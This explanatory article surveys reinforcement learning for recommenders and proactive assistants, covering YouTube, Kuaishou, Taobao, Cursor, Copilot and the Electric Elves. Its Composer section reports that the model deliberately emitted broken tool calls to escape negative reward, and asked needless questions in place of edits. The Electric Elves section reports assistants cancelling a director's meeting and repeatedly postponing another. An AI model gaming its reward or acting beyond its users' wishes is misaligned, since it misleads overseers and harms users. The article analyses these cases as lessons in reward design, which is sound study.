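Their top-K correction starts from the chance that an item appears anywhere on the page. If the system draws $K$ items independently from the policy and drops duplicates, that chance is $1 - (1 - \pi(a \mid s))^K$. Using it in place of $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the corrected gradient multiplies each update by

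$$\lambda_K = K\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}.$$

For $K = 16$, the multiplier is close to 16 when an item's probability is tiny, about 3.3 when it is 10%, and less than 0.1 when it is 30%, because by then the item is almost certain to be on the page. The learner therefore raises a good item's probability until the item is likely to appear, then lets other items gain probability. In the two-slot simulation, this also gave the item with a reward of 9 a substantial probability. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one item per page and that an item's return does not depend on its neighbours. Both assumptions are simplifications, and the second is especially so when two videos cover the same news.

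The live result was clearer than for the standard correction. Viewing time rose by 0.85% over the policy with the standard correction, and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. When the team later tested a return to $K = 1$, viewing time fell by 0.66%. Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 reduced it by 0.52%, so an apparently minor setting mattered almost as much as the new formula. Such sensitivity to settings is common in the field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges.

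### Correcting across a listening session

A single weight corrects for the current choice but not for the choices that follow it. The return after one song depends on the next few songs, and a new policy would pick different ones. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, multiply the ratios for up to ten consecutive recommendations and cap the product:

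$$w_t = \min\Big(c,\ \prod_{k=t}^{t+9} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\beta(a_k \mid s_k)}\Big).$$

The policy was trained on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions with music tracks, with the last week held out for testing. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. Tracks the listener looked up herself are part of the state, but they don't count toward the reward. The reward is 1 for a like plus 0.1 times the share of the track she listened to, so one like counts as much as ten complete listens. The discount factor is 0.9.

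To compare policies without deploying them, Matveev and colleagues combined logged rewards with a model that predicts listeners' responses. Their estimates of the return per session were:

| Training method | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Old policy, measured from the log | 0.586 |
| Predict the next track | 0.605 |
| Predict the next track that the listener liked or finished | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 0.613 |
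| REINFORCE with one weight | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE with up to ten weights | 0.631 |

Without a correction, REINFORCE did worse than imitating the recommendations that had gone well. The first weight produced about two thirds of the gain from the correction, and the next nine produced the rest. With fifteen weights, the estimate fell to 0.630.

The best cap on the weights was 0.5, which is surprisingly low. The new policy starts as a copy of the estimated old one, so every weight starts at 1 and the cap immediately cuts it to 0.5. Rare tracks therefore can't get a boost like the one item 10 received. The correction can only reduce the influence of sequences that the new policy has become much less likely to follow.

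All these results are offline, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on the estimator. The full method beats imitating liked or finished tracks by 2% on the combined estimate in the table, by 10% on an estimate that uses only reweighted logs, and by 0.2% on one that uses only the response model. A difference of 0.2% could easily disappear with real listeners.

Matveev and colleagues also used the response model to choose tracks. The software simulates several possible continuations of eight tracks, predicts the listener's response to each track, and plays the first track of the best continuation. Simulating more continuations raised the estimated returns, even for policies that had learned only to imitate. But the same model chose the continuation and estimated its return, so the test could not detect songs that the model overrates.

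### What the choice of reward does

Even with a perfect correction, designers must still decide what to reward. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two rewards in live tests on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and its companion app, Kuaishou Lite, which together have 400 million daily users. OneRec works somewhat like a language model, but instead of words it generates short codes for videos.

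One version of OneRec learned from a reward model, a trained model that scores proposed videos by combining several objectives. Scoring extra proposals takes computing time, so the system did this for only 1% of users.

The other version learned from users' responses to videos they had seen. The software compared each playing time with the same user's playing times for videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch on this comparison got +1, videos that users marked "dislike" got −1, and the rest got 0. A third version used both kinds of reward. The table shows each version's change relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1.

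| App and measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou: watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Kuaishou: likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Lite: time in app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Lite: watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Lite: likes | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |
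| Lite: comments | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

All three versions also had a new network design, so the gains over OneRec-V1 are not due to the reward alone. The differences between columns are more informative: on Kuaishou, user feedback brought 0.07 percentage points more watch time than the reward model but about 4 points fewer likes. On Lite, the reward model was ahead on both, though user feedback still had a small lead in time spent in the app.

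The report gives two reasons to prefer user feedback. It avoids scoring extra proposals, and it lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without giving the designers what they wanted, for example by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. But the test does not show whether real responses are better than predicted ones, because the two rewards also counted different things. The reward model included several kinds of interaction, while the feedback reward was mostly playing time. A reward model for playing time alone might have given results much like the second column. It is safer to conclude that each policy improved most on what its reward emphasised. Playing time is also only a proxy for what the designers want, even when it comes directly from users.

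Another live test in the same report is relevant to the bias in logged data. Both groups used the feedback reward and about the same number of training examples. One group learned only from videos that Kuaishou's older system had chosen. The team could not recover that system's probabilities, so it set the policy ratio to 1, which applied no correction. In this group, watch time on Kuaishou rose by 1.05%, but video views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. The other group also learned from videos that OneRec had chosen, and its watch time rose by 0.65%, views by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. This fits the ten-item example, in which uncorrected learning reproduces the old policy's tendencies, although the test did not isolate that cause.

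A policy can affect outcomes that its reward does not measure. When OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a separate test group, likes and comments rose sharply, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Lite. To address this, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2027) gives new videos, shares and watch time their own small add-on models, each with a fixed quota of candidates. In a live test, this system raised the measure for new content by 2.09% relative to the existing setup.

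### Daily updates at Taobao

Tastes and stock change quickly in online shopping, so a policy can become outdated. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, that suggests searches before the user types anything. A language model uses the user's profile and recent behaviour to generate a ranked list of queries.

The main reward for each query is the click probability predicted by the ranking model Taobao already uses. Other parts of the reward favour queries of a suitable length that resemble a reference list, and penalise repetition among the recommended queries. Each day the company retrains the ranking model on the latest clicks, then trains the language model further against the new predictions. In a ten-day live test, these daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate compared with leaving the policy unchanged.

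In a separate thirty-day test, the whole system produced a 10.31% increase in orders that Taobao attributed to the suggestions. That increase also reflects the switch to a language model and a new way of serving its suggestions, so an offline comparison gives a better idea of what reinforcement learning added. For the simpler of the two models, reinforcement learning raised the share of target queries that the system found from 4.4% to 6.8%. The suggestions also became slightly less varied, with the number of product categories per user falling from 7.5 to 6.7.

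### Is it only learning to agree with the ranking model?

Matveev and colleagues object that deployed systems such as OneRec mostly learn to be consistent with a ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. If the reward for showing item $a$ is the ranking model's score $f(s, a)$, and later rewards do not count, the expected reward is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, f(s, a)$, so the best policy always shows the highest-scoring item. Training can help the policy find that item faster, but it can't add any information about users that the ranking model lacks.

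Taobao's system fits this description closely, because user clicks reach its language model mainly through the ranking model's predictions. The language model's earlier supervised training also used lists that the ranking model had ordered. The daily updates probably helped because they passed on fresher predictions. OneRec-V1 also relied entirely on a reward model for its reinforcement learning.

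Training a policy to agree with a ranking model can still be useful. The ranking model has learned from real responses, but it can only sort the candidates it receives, whereas the policy can propose good ones from a huge catalogue. However, the policy may learn to recommend whatever the ranking model overrates, and training won't correct this error until the ranking model is updated with users' responses.

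The objection fits other systems less well. Kuaishou's most widely tested version of OneRec-V2 learned from users' playing times and dislikes, without a reward model. Chen and colleagues trained on real responses and added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so the reward for a video could include what the user watched next. In Wang and colleagues' system, only the watch-time part learns by policy optimisation. The parts for shares and new videos use ordinary supervised learning to imitate selected examples from the log.

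The second half of the objection, about long-term reward, is harder to answer. OneRec-V2's feedback reward scores one video at a time, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the system relies on hand-written rules to connect short-term and long-term returns. Matveev and colleagues themselves count reward only until the end of a listening session, and YouTube's reward covered at most 10 hours. None of these rewards depends on whether the user is satisfied a month later.

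## Learning when to offer help, when to act and when to ask

A video site always shows something, so its policy only has to choose what to show. An assistant that works alongside a person can also stay silent, and often should, because even a suggestion that is ignored takes a moment of the person's attention.

### Horvitz's threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar with the appointment filled in.

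Leave asking aside for a moment. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the service. If she does, acting leaves her better off than doing nothing by some amount $B$. If she doesn't, acting leaves her worse off by $C$. Acting is the better choice when $pB > (1-p)C$, which means when

$$p > p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

If an unwanted calendar window does twice as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when $p$, the probability that the user wants the window, is above two thirds. The threshold rises when she is deep in another task, because an unwanted window then does more harm. It falls when her screen is larger, because the window covers less of her work, and when she is in a hurry, because she loses more if the help doesn't come.

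Asking her first usually costs less than a wrong action but brings less than a right one. Horvitz puts a value between 0 and 1 on each outcome. For the meeting assistant, the values might be these:

| The assistant's choice | She wants the reply sent | She doesn't want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the reply | 1 | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stays silent | 0.5 | 1 |

If the assistant cannot ask, it should send the reply when $p$ is above 0.67 and otherwise stay silent. If it can ask, it should stay silent when $p$ is below 0.33, ask when $p$ is between 0.33 and 0.89, and send the reply when $p$ is above 0.89. Asking therefore replaces silence between 0.33 and 0.67, and replaces sending between 0.67 and 0.89.

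The thresholds depend on how much value is lost by asking. If the value of an unneeded question falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the assistant should ask only at probabilities between 0.56 and 0.83, so it stays silent more often and sends more replies without asking. If asking loses no value, so that both values in the middle row are 1, it is the best choice at every probability short of certainty.

LookOut kept learning after installation. If the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, it saved that message as a new example of one relevant to scheduling. It could also learn how long to wait before offering help, since people spent more time on longer messages before they turned to the calendar. The software learned the probabilities, but the values of the outcomes, including how much a mistake mattered, came from default settings or from the user, who could also set the two thresholds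 directly.

### Cursor Tab

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains Tab with a policy gradient. It describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

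If the user accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the best policy shows the first and withholds the second. This is Horvitz's formula with $B = 0.75$ and $C = 0.25$. Designers who wanted a threshold of 40% would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the chance that Tab will jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

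LookOut compared an explicit probability with a threshold. Tab has no such separate estimate, because training changes the model that writes the suggestions. The model can learn to show nothing or to write something the user is more likely to accept.

Training of this kind needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The policy also has to keep exploring, because when it makes no suggestion, it gets no data on how the user would have responded to one.

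The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher.

### Why a higher accept rate may not mean more help

If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

The new Tab model reduced the number of suggestions users rejected. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant. If Tab had started from the same rate, users would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. In the same period, the new model would show 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49. Users would benefit from 21 fewer useless interruptions, but they wouldn't accept more code.

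GitHub's figures for Copilot allow the same calculation. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (November 2025) compares three releases with the versions they replaced. The last column below multiplies the first two changes. This assumes that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied total accepted |
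|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The November release had the highest acceptance rate of the three but the fewest accepted suggestions in total, while April had the lowest rate and the most accepted suggestions. Developers hid suggestions 17.5% to 25.6% less often than before in all three releases. GitHub cut the number of suggestions in May because developers had complained that there were too many, so the lower total may well have been what most of them wanted. Others asked for a more assertive assistant, and GitHub says it is exploring a version that adapts to each developer. GitHub also used reinforcement learning, but the reward came from a large language model that graded the proposed edits, so the training did not directly reward getting developers to press Tab.

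Even the total number of acceptances is a rough measure, because it counts a closing bracket the same as a whole function. Users may also delete what they accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports the number of characters that users accepted and then kept. With a new model, that number rose by 20% and the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

### Filters that predict acceptance

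A product can also leave the model that writes suggestions unchanged and add a second model that decides whether to show them. Copilot had a small filter like this in 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, it combined 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. They guessed that the score was meant to predict acceptance.

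Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a threshold from the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion costs her the time to check it, plus any time she spends waiting for it. If she accepts it, she may have to edit it, but she avoids writing the code herself. It saves time on average only if the probability of acceptance is above

$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after a rejection} - \text{editing time after an acceptance}}.$$

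For example, if code takes 20 seconds to write but a suggested version takes only 5 seconds to correct, accepting the suggestion saves 15 seconds. If the suggestion appears at once and takes 3 seconds to check, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. A longer suggestion might take longer to check but save much more writing, so the right threshold differs between suggestions.

In practice these times were hard to predict. The best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so Mozannar and colleagues predicted only acceptance. They used two weeks of records from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, covering about 169,000 suggestions. Their filter has two stages. In clear cases, the first stage uses the code and the user's recent responses to determine whether to show a suggestion before Copilot generates one. For instance, a user who has just rejected thirty suggestions in a row is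 unlikely to want the next one. In less clear cases, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model uses it to determine whether to show it.

One setting would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and users had in fact rejected 94.7% of those. A stronger setting, which didn't try to save computing time, would have hidden 52.9%, of which users had rejected 91.3%. For every 100 suggestions in the original log, that works out as follows:

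| Filter | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 22.5% |
| Weaker | 74.7 | 21.2 | 53.5 | 28% |
| Stronger | 47.1 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 38% |

(For the stronger filter the paper gives a rate of 45.6%, which it expects to be too high. Subtracting the useful suggestions that the filter would have hidden gives 38%.)

The stronger filter removes more than 60% of the rejections, but it also hides a fifth of the suggestions that users accepted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a rejection is. With Cursor's simplified rewards, the three rows score −2.5, 2.5 and 6.1, so the stronger filter is clearly best. With rewards of 0.95 and −0.05, they score 17.5, 17.4 and 15.5, so having no filter is slightly better. We can't tell from the acceptance data which rewards are right, because a rejection looks the same in the log whether it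 took half a second of the programmer's time or broke her concentration.

The log also omits much of what leads programmers to reject a suggestion. In earlier work, the same team had 21 programmers rewatch their sessions and label what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with these labels and 62% without them. A filter that uses only the code may therefore classify a suggestion as bad when it was just badly timed.

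The evaluation was retrospective, so it can't show whether the filter would make programmers faster. Mozannar and colleagues add that a rejected suggestion may still have given the programmer an idea, and that acceptance stops being a good measure once it becomes the target.

They tested this last point by asking what would happen if Copilot chose the suggestion with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. This could favor short suggestions, because if each line of a five-line suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, the first line alone is right 90% of the time and all five only 59% of the time. They took correct solutions to 164 small programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used a model to score how likely each piece was to be accepted. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the highest score went to a piece from the first fifth of the solution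 in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it went to a single token (a word or part of one). Every full solution was correct, so errors in the longer pieces can't explain why fragments scored higher. However, the model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may account for some of the difference.

### The cost of reading a suggestion

The same trade-off appears in ordinary typing, where the saving from a suggestion is only a few letters. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, wrote the cost of reading into the reward. They measure everything in units of the time it takes to write one character. A suggestion of $L$ characters costs $\alpha L + \beta$ whether or not the user accepts it, where $\alpha$ is the reading time per character and $\beta$ is the cost of moving her eyes to the suggestion. An accepted suggestion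 also saves $L$, so showing it is worthwhile when $pL > \alpha L + \beta$, or

$$p > \alpha + \frac{\beta}{L}.$$

They first estimated $\alpha$ as 40/521 and $\beta$ as 60/521, because writing a character took 521 milliseconds with their intended input method, which uses sensors to detect handwriting from muscle signals. With these values, the threshold is about 13% for two characters and 9% for ten.

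This rule applies to one suggestion at a time, but the assistant can also wait for another letter. Suppose the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to be typing "this" or "they". If the penalty for reading a suggestion is high, at $\alpha = 0.4$, guessing now has an expected immediate reward of 0.085, so a policy that ignores future rewards makes the guess. Waiting one letter reveals the word, and a correct suggestion is then worth 0.485. Guessing now and trying again after a wrong guess is worth only 0.33 in total, so waiting is better. At the first estimate of $\alpha$, about 0.08, guessing at once is better.

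In simulations with an ideal user who made no typing errors and accepted every correct word, reinforcement learning did not clearly outperform a fixed rule that showed a word whenever the language model gave it a probability above 0.3. The best learned policy had an average return of 9.37, compared with 9.27 for the fixed rule, a difference within the margin of error.

Chitnis and colleagues then measured how much reading suggestions slows typing by asking nine people to type 42 sentences with and without them. A suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds if it matched what the person was typing and about 50 if it didn't, and longer suggestions caused no more delay than short ones. People also didn't become less willing to accept suggestions as the session went on. When the reward accounted for these delays, the best fixed threshold fell to zero, which means the software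 should always show its top guess.

That answer is incomplete, because earlier research had found that people dislike suggestions that are always on, and that they sometimes prefer having suggestions even when these slow them down. A delay of 50 milliseconds accounts for the time a wrong word takes but not the annoyance it causes. The result probably doesn't apply to code, where a suggestion may be several lines long and take seconds to check.

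### Choosing the form of help

An assistant that has decided to help can give the answer, give a reason or wait for the user to ask. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained policies to make this choice. The training was offline, meaning that the policies learned from a fixed set of earlier data.

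Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. One such person, for instance, wanted to become more flexible, which made pilates a better choice than running. A simulated AI offered advice, and about a quarter of it was wrong. The policy had four actions:

- no help
- an explanation that stopped short of naming an answer
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that showed the recommendation and explanation if the participant clicked it

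Each of the 64 states combined one of four topics with four yes-or-no facts: whether the AI's advice was correct, whether the participant had done well on the topic so far, whether she had done well on the opening questions, and whether she scored high on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

The reward was $(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$, where $p$ is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and $d$ is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same topic correctly without help. Buçinca and colleagues collected data from 142 people who received the four kinds of help largely at random, then applied Q-learning, which updates an estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They set $\lambda = 0$ and ignored future rewards to optimize for accuracy, and used $\lambda = 1$ with a discount factor of 0.99 to optimize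 for skill.

The two objectives led to different policies. The accuracy policy tended to show a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right and to withhold help when the AI was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, the skill policy favoured explanations without an answer, so participants had to work out the answer themselves.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, compared these policies with each other and with simpler rules:

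| Experiment and measure | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| First: accuracy with help | Accuracy policy beat constant recommendations, but not clearly the skill policy | Accuracy policy beat both |
| First: later test without help | Skill policy beat the accuracy policy, but not constant recommendations | No clear difference |
| Second: accuracy with help | Accuracy policy beat the skill policy and all the simpler rules | Same |
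| Second: later test without help | No clear difference among the policies | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy with the accuracy policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In the second, the other group reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI. People with AI advice rarely do better than the AI alone, and often do worse.

But the policy used information about whether the AI's advice was correct, which no real assistant would have. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A working system would have to rely on the AI's estimate of its own confidence, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice. The reported gain in accuracy is therefore roughly an upper limit on what such a system would achieve.

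The results for skill are weak, partly because the policy had less to learn from. Each participant answered only a few test questions, and none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. The second experiment also gave people less chance to learn, with help on 15 questions instead of 21. In that experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from constant explanations than from constant recommendations, but they also followed the AI's wrong advice more often, which suggests that the objectives can conflict.

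None of these rewards depends on whether the participant accepts the recommendation. The policy gets nothing when a participant follows a wrong recommendation, whereas a policy rewarded for acceptance would get +1. Withholding the reward in such cases requires an answer key, which a coding assistant or a calendar rarely has.

Different forms of help can carry different penalties. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates an assistant that watches a user who has to remember an object while crossing a small maze. The assistant can do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or say which way to go for a larger one. It infers from the user's movements how quickly the user forgets. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, to give moderately forgetful users reminders and some directions, and to rely mainly on directions for users who would forget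 a reminder at once. It would be harder to infer how quickly real people forget, since the simulated users forgot exactly as the assistant's model assumed.

### Composer: learning from whole coding tasks

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. The user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code, or asks her a question first. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended the method it had used for Tab to this model. The company's main reason was that simulated training reproduces the computer well, including its file system, but is much worse at imitating a user who may change her mind.

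Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction between users and the current version of Composer.
2. The software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark, to catch any serious loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

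The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, but the rewards are noisy, and the method needs large batches of them to make progress. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit.

In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are better evidence than a Tab press because they depend on what the user did after seeing the result. But like the accept rate, they would also improve if the model attempted only the safest edits, so they are most informative when the amount of editing stays the same, and at one point during Composer's training it changed.

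### Two reward hacks

The first problem came from broken tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing calls in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it looked like a technical fault. Composer then learned to write a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, because a discarded example never received a negative reward.

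Broken calls can become more likely even if none of them receives a positive reward. When a real attempt at a hard task fails, the policy gradient lowers its probability. Because probabilities add up to one, those of the other actions rise, including that of the broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and scoring them as negative.

The second problem was harder to spot, because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it had no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Illustrative numbers show why. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0:

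| Request | Chance of a good edit | Expected reward for editing | Reward for asking | Reward for asking if a needless question costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Clear but difficult | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ambiguous | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

When questions carry no penalty, the policy should ask about both the second and third requests, even though the second is clear and the user's answer would add nothing. The last column includes a penalty for needless questions. With that penalty, editing is best for the first two requests and asking is best for the third, which is ambiguous.

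In this table the problem doesn't affect the easy request, so editing would stop falling at some point. Jackson and colleagues write that at Cursor, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive never reversed, and editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. They don't describe the quirk, but a reward that penalised bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have this effect, since even an edit with a 90% chance of success would score −0.1 on average, while a question would score 0. A meeting assistant whose questions carry no penalty has the same problem. Cursor noticed the fall by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

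Penalising needless questions requires some way to recognise them. The software could count a question as needless if the user replies "just do it", but many users will answer a needless question without objecting. Another remedy is to give the question credit for the edit that follows it, which means rewarding the whole conversation.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor accepts that learning from live use gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula can have a flaw. But it argues that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is nothing outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong. Real users want their code to work and will object if it doesn't, so every attempted hack helps Cursor find a flaw in its training system.

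This holds for failures that users notice soon and respond to in a way the software records. If Composer claims to have fixed a crash and the program crashes again a minute later, the user will probably say so or undo the edit, and the model would lose reward even if it had learned to satisfy the benchmark. With a new version every few hours, Cursor can also correct such a fault before it gets much worse.

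Its own two cases fit the argument less well. The system discarded the evidence of broken tool calls, so those calls went unpenalised and a user's annoyance could not have affected the reward. In the case of the questions, a chart of the editing rate alerted Cursor to the problem. Users may well have been irritated, but their irritation didn't make the reward discourage the questions. In both cases, employees had to recognise the behaviour as a fault and rewrite the rules.

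The reply is also conditional. Jackson and colleagues write, correctly, that raising the reward leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but a reward hack is by definition a case where it doesn't. The condition is most doubtful for harm that users can't see, such as a security flaw discovered months later or code that works but is hard to maintain. Most failures in the ChatGPT conversations described earlier drew no complaint, and a policy can learn to produce more failures like these without any user reporting a bug.

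Cursor expects user feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks in the background and users return only every few hours. Users would then judge a finished result instead of a single edit, which should make each response more informative. They would also respond less often and later, so an agent's faulty habit could affect more work before anyone had the evidence to correct it.

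## Learning how much to do without asking

An agent that works for hours in the background needs a rule for which decisions it can make alone. An early system that tried to learn such a rule from users' answers ran in an office in 2000. Its mistakes led its designers to plan with explicit penalties instead.

### The Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants called Fridays, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday could postpone a meeting when its user was running late, volunteer her to give a research talk, order her lunch and post her location on a web page. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe the system, called the Electric Elves, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which first appeared in 2002.

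At first the assistants learned from examples. Whenever a Friday faced a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. Her choices trained a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the situation that ends in an action. Her answers about future decisions trained a second tree, which determined whether Friday should act alone or ask her.

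Early tests were promising, but when the tree's answer was to ask, Friday waited for a reply indefinitely. Colleagues sat in the meeting room without knowing whether the user was coming. The team added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. Once the assistants were running day and night, they made some serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
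- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's own Friday volunteered him for a talk he was unwilling to give.

The examples recorded what users had chosen, but not how much a wrong choice would matter. When a tree is trained only to match those choices, a cancelled meeting with the director and a needless five-minute delay each count as one error. The tree also makes each decision separately, so it doesn't account for the combined nuisance of fifty short delays. Scerri and his co-authors thought the trees might eventually have learned all the exceptions, but only from a very large amount of data.

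### Planning with costs

In the new version, asking and acting became steps in a longer plan. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes to give her more time, ask again, and make the decision itself only if she still hadn't replied. The value of a plan depends on how good her decision and Friday's are likely to be, how likely she is to reply, and how much the wait costs everyone else. For the plan of asking first and acting if no reply comes, a simplified formula is

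$$V = P(\text{reply})\, q_{\text{user}} + P(\text{no reply})\, q_{\text{Friday}} - \text{cost of waiting},$$

where $q$ is the expected value of each one's decision.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, Friday's own decision is worth 4, and waiting five minutes for her reply subtracts 1. If she replies within that time 60% of the time, and Friday decides when she doesn't, asking first is worth 6 + 1.6 − 1 = 6.6, compared with 4 for acting at once. But if Friday might cancel the director's meeting, its decision could be worth −20 on average, and the same plan is worth 6 − 8 − 1 = −3. If Friday can also postpone the meeting, which subtracts another 2 but raises the chance of a reply to 95%, the plan is worth 9.5 − 1 − 3 = 5.5.

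Scerri and colleagues calculated such values for real meetings. For a small meeting where the user was an active participant and was still in her office, the values were 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking first, and −277 for waiting for her indefinitely. For a large meeting that she would attend passively, when she was away from the department, acting at once and asking first both had a value of 14.6. Because the best plan varied, Friday solved a Markov decision process with 2,800 states for each meeting. Its reward function effectively ruled out a fourth postponement.

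Users could add their own rules, for example that Friday must never move a meeting to lunchtime or must always ask in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planner treated these rules as absolute. If the rules forbade every action in some situation, the planner also avoided any earlier action that could lead to that situation.

Between June and December 2000 the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes without asking. None of the four mistakes happened again, and most remaining errors were minor, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. But the group was small and included the designers. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't classify them as late and postpone the meeting.

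This version relied on its designers for the costs and probabilities, and it assumed that any user who replied was right.

### Competence-aware systems

Basich and colleagues also plan with costs, but their system learns from experience how a person responds at each level of autonomy. They call it a competence-aware system. It combines three models:

- The domain model describes the task without the person. It contains the states, the possible actions, the cost of each action and a goal, such as an office where a robot has to deliver a parcel. It also gives the probability $p(s' \mid s, x)$ that doing $x$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
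- The autonomy model contains the levels, the autonomy profile $\kappa(s, x)$ and any cost of operating at a particular level, such as the wait to reach a remote operator.
- The feedback model contains the probability of each response at each level and the cost to the person of giving it. It also includes $h(s' \mid s, x)$, the probability that the task ends up in state $s'$ when she takes over.

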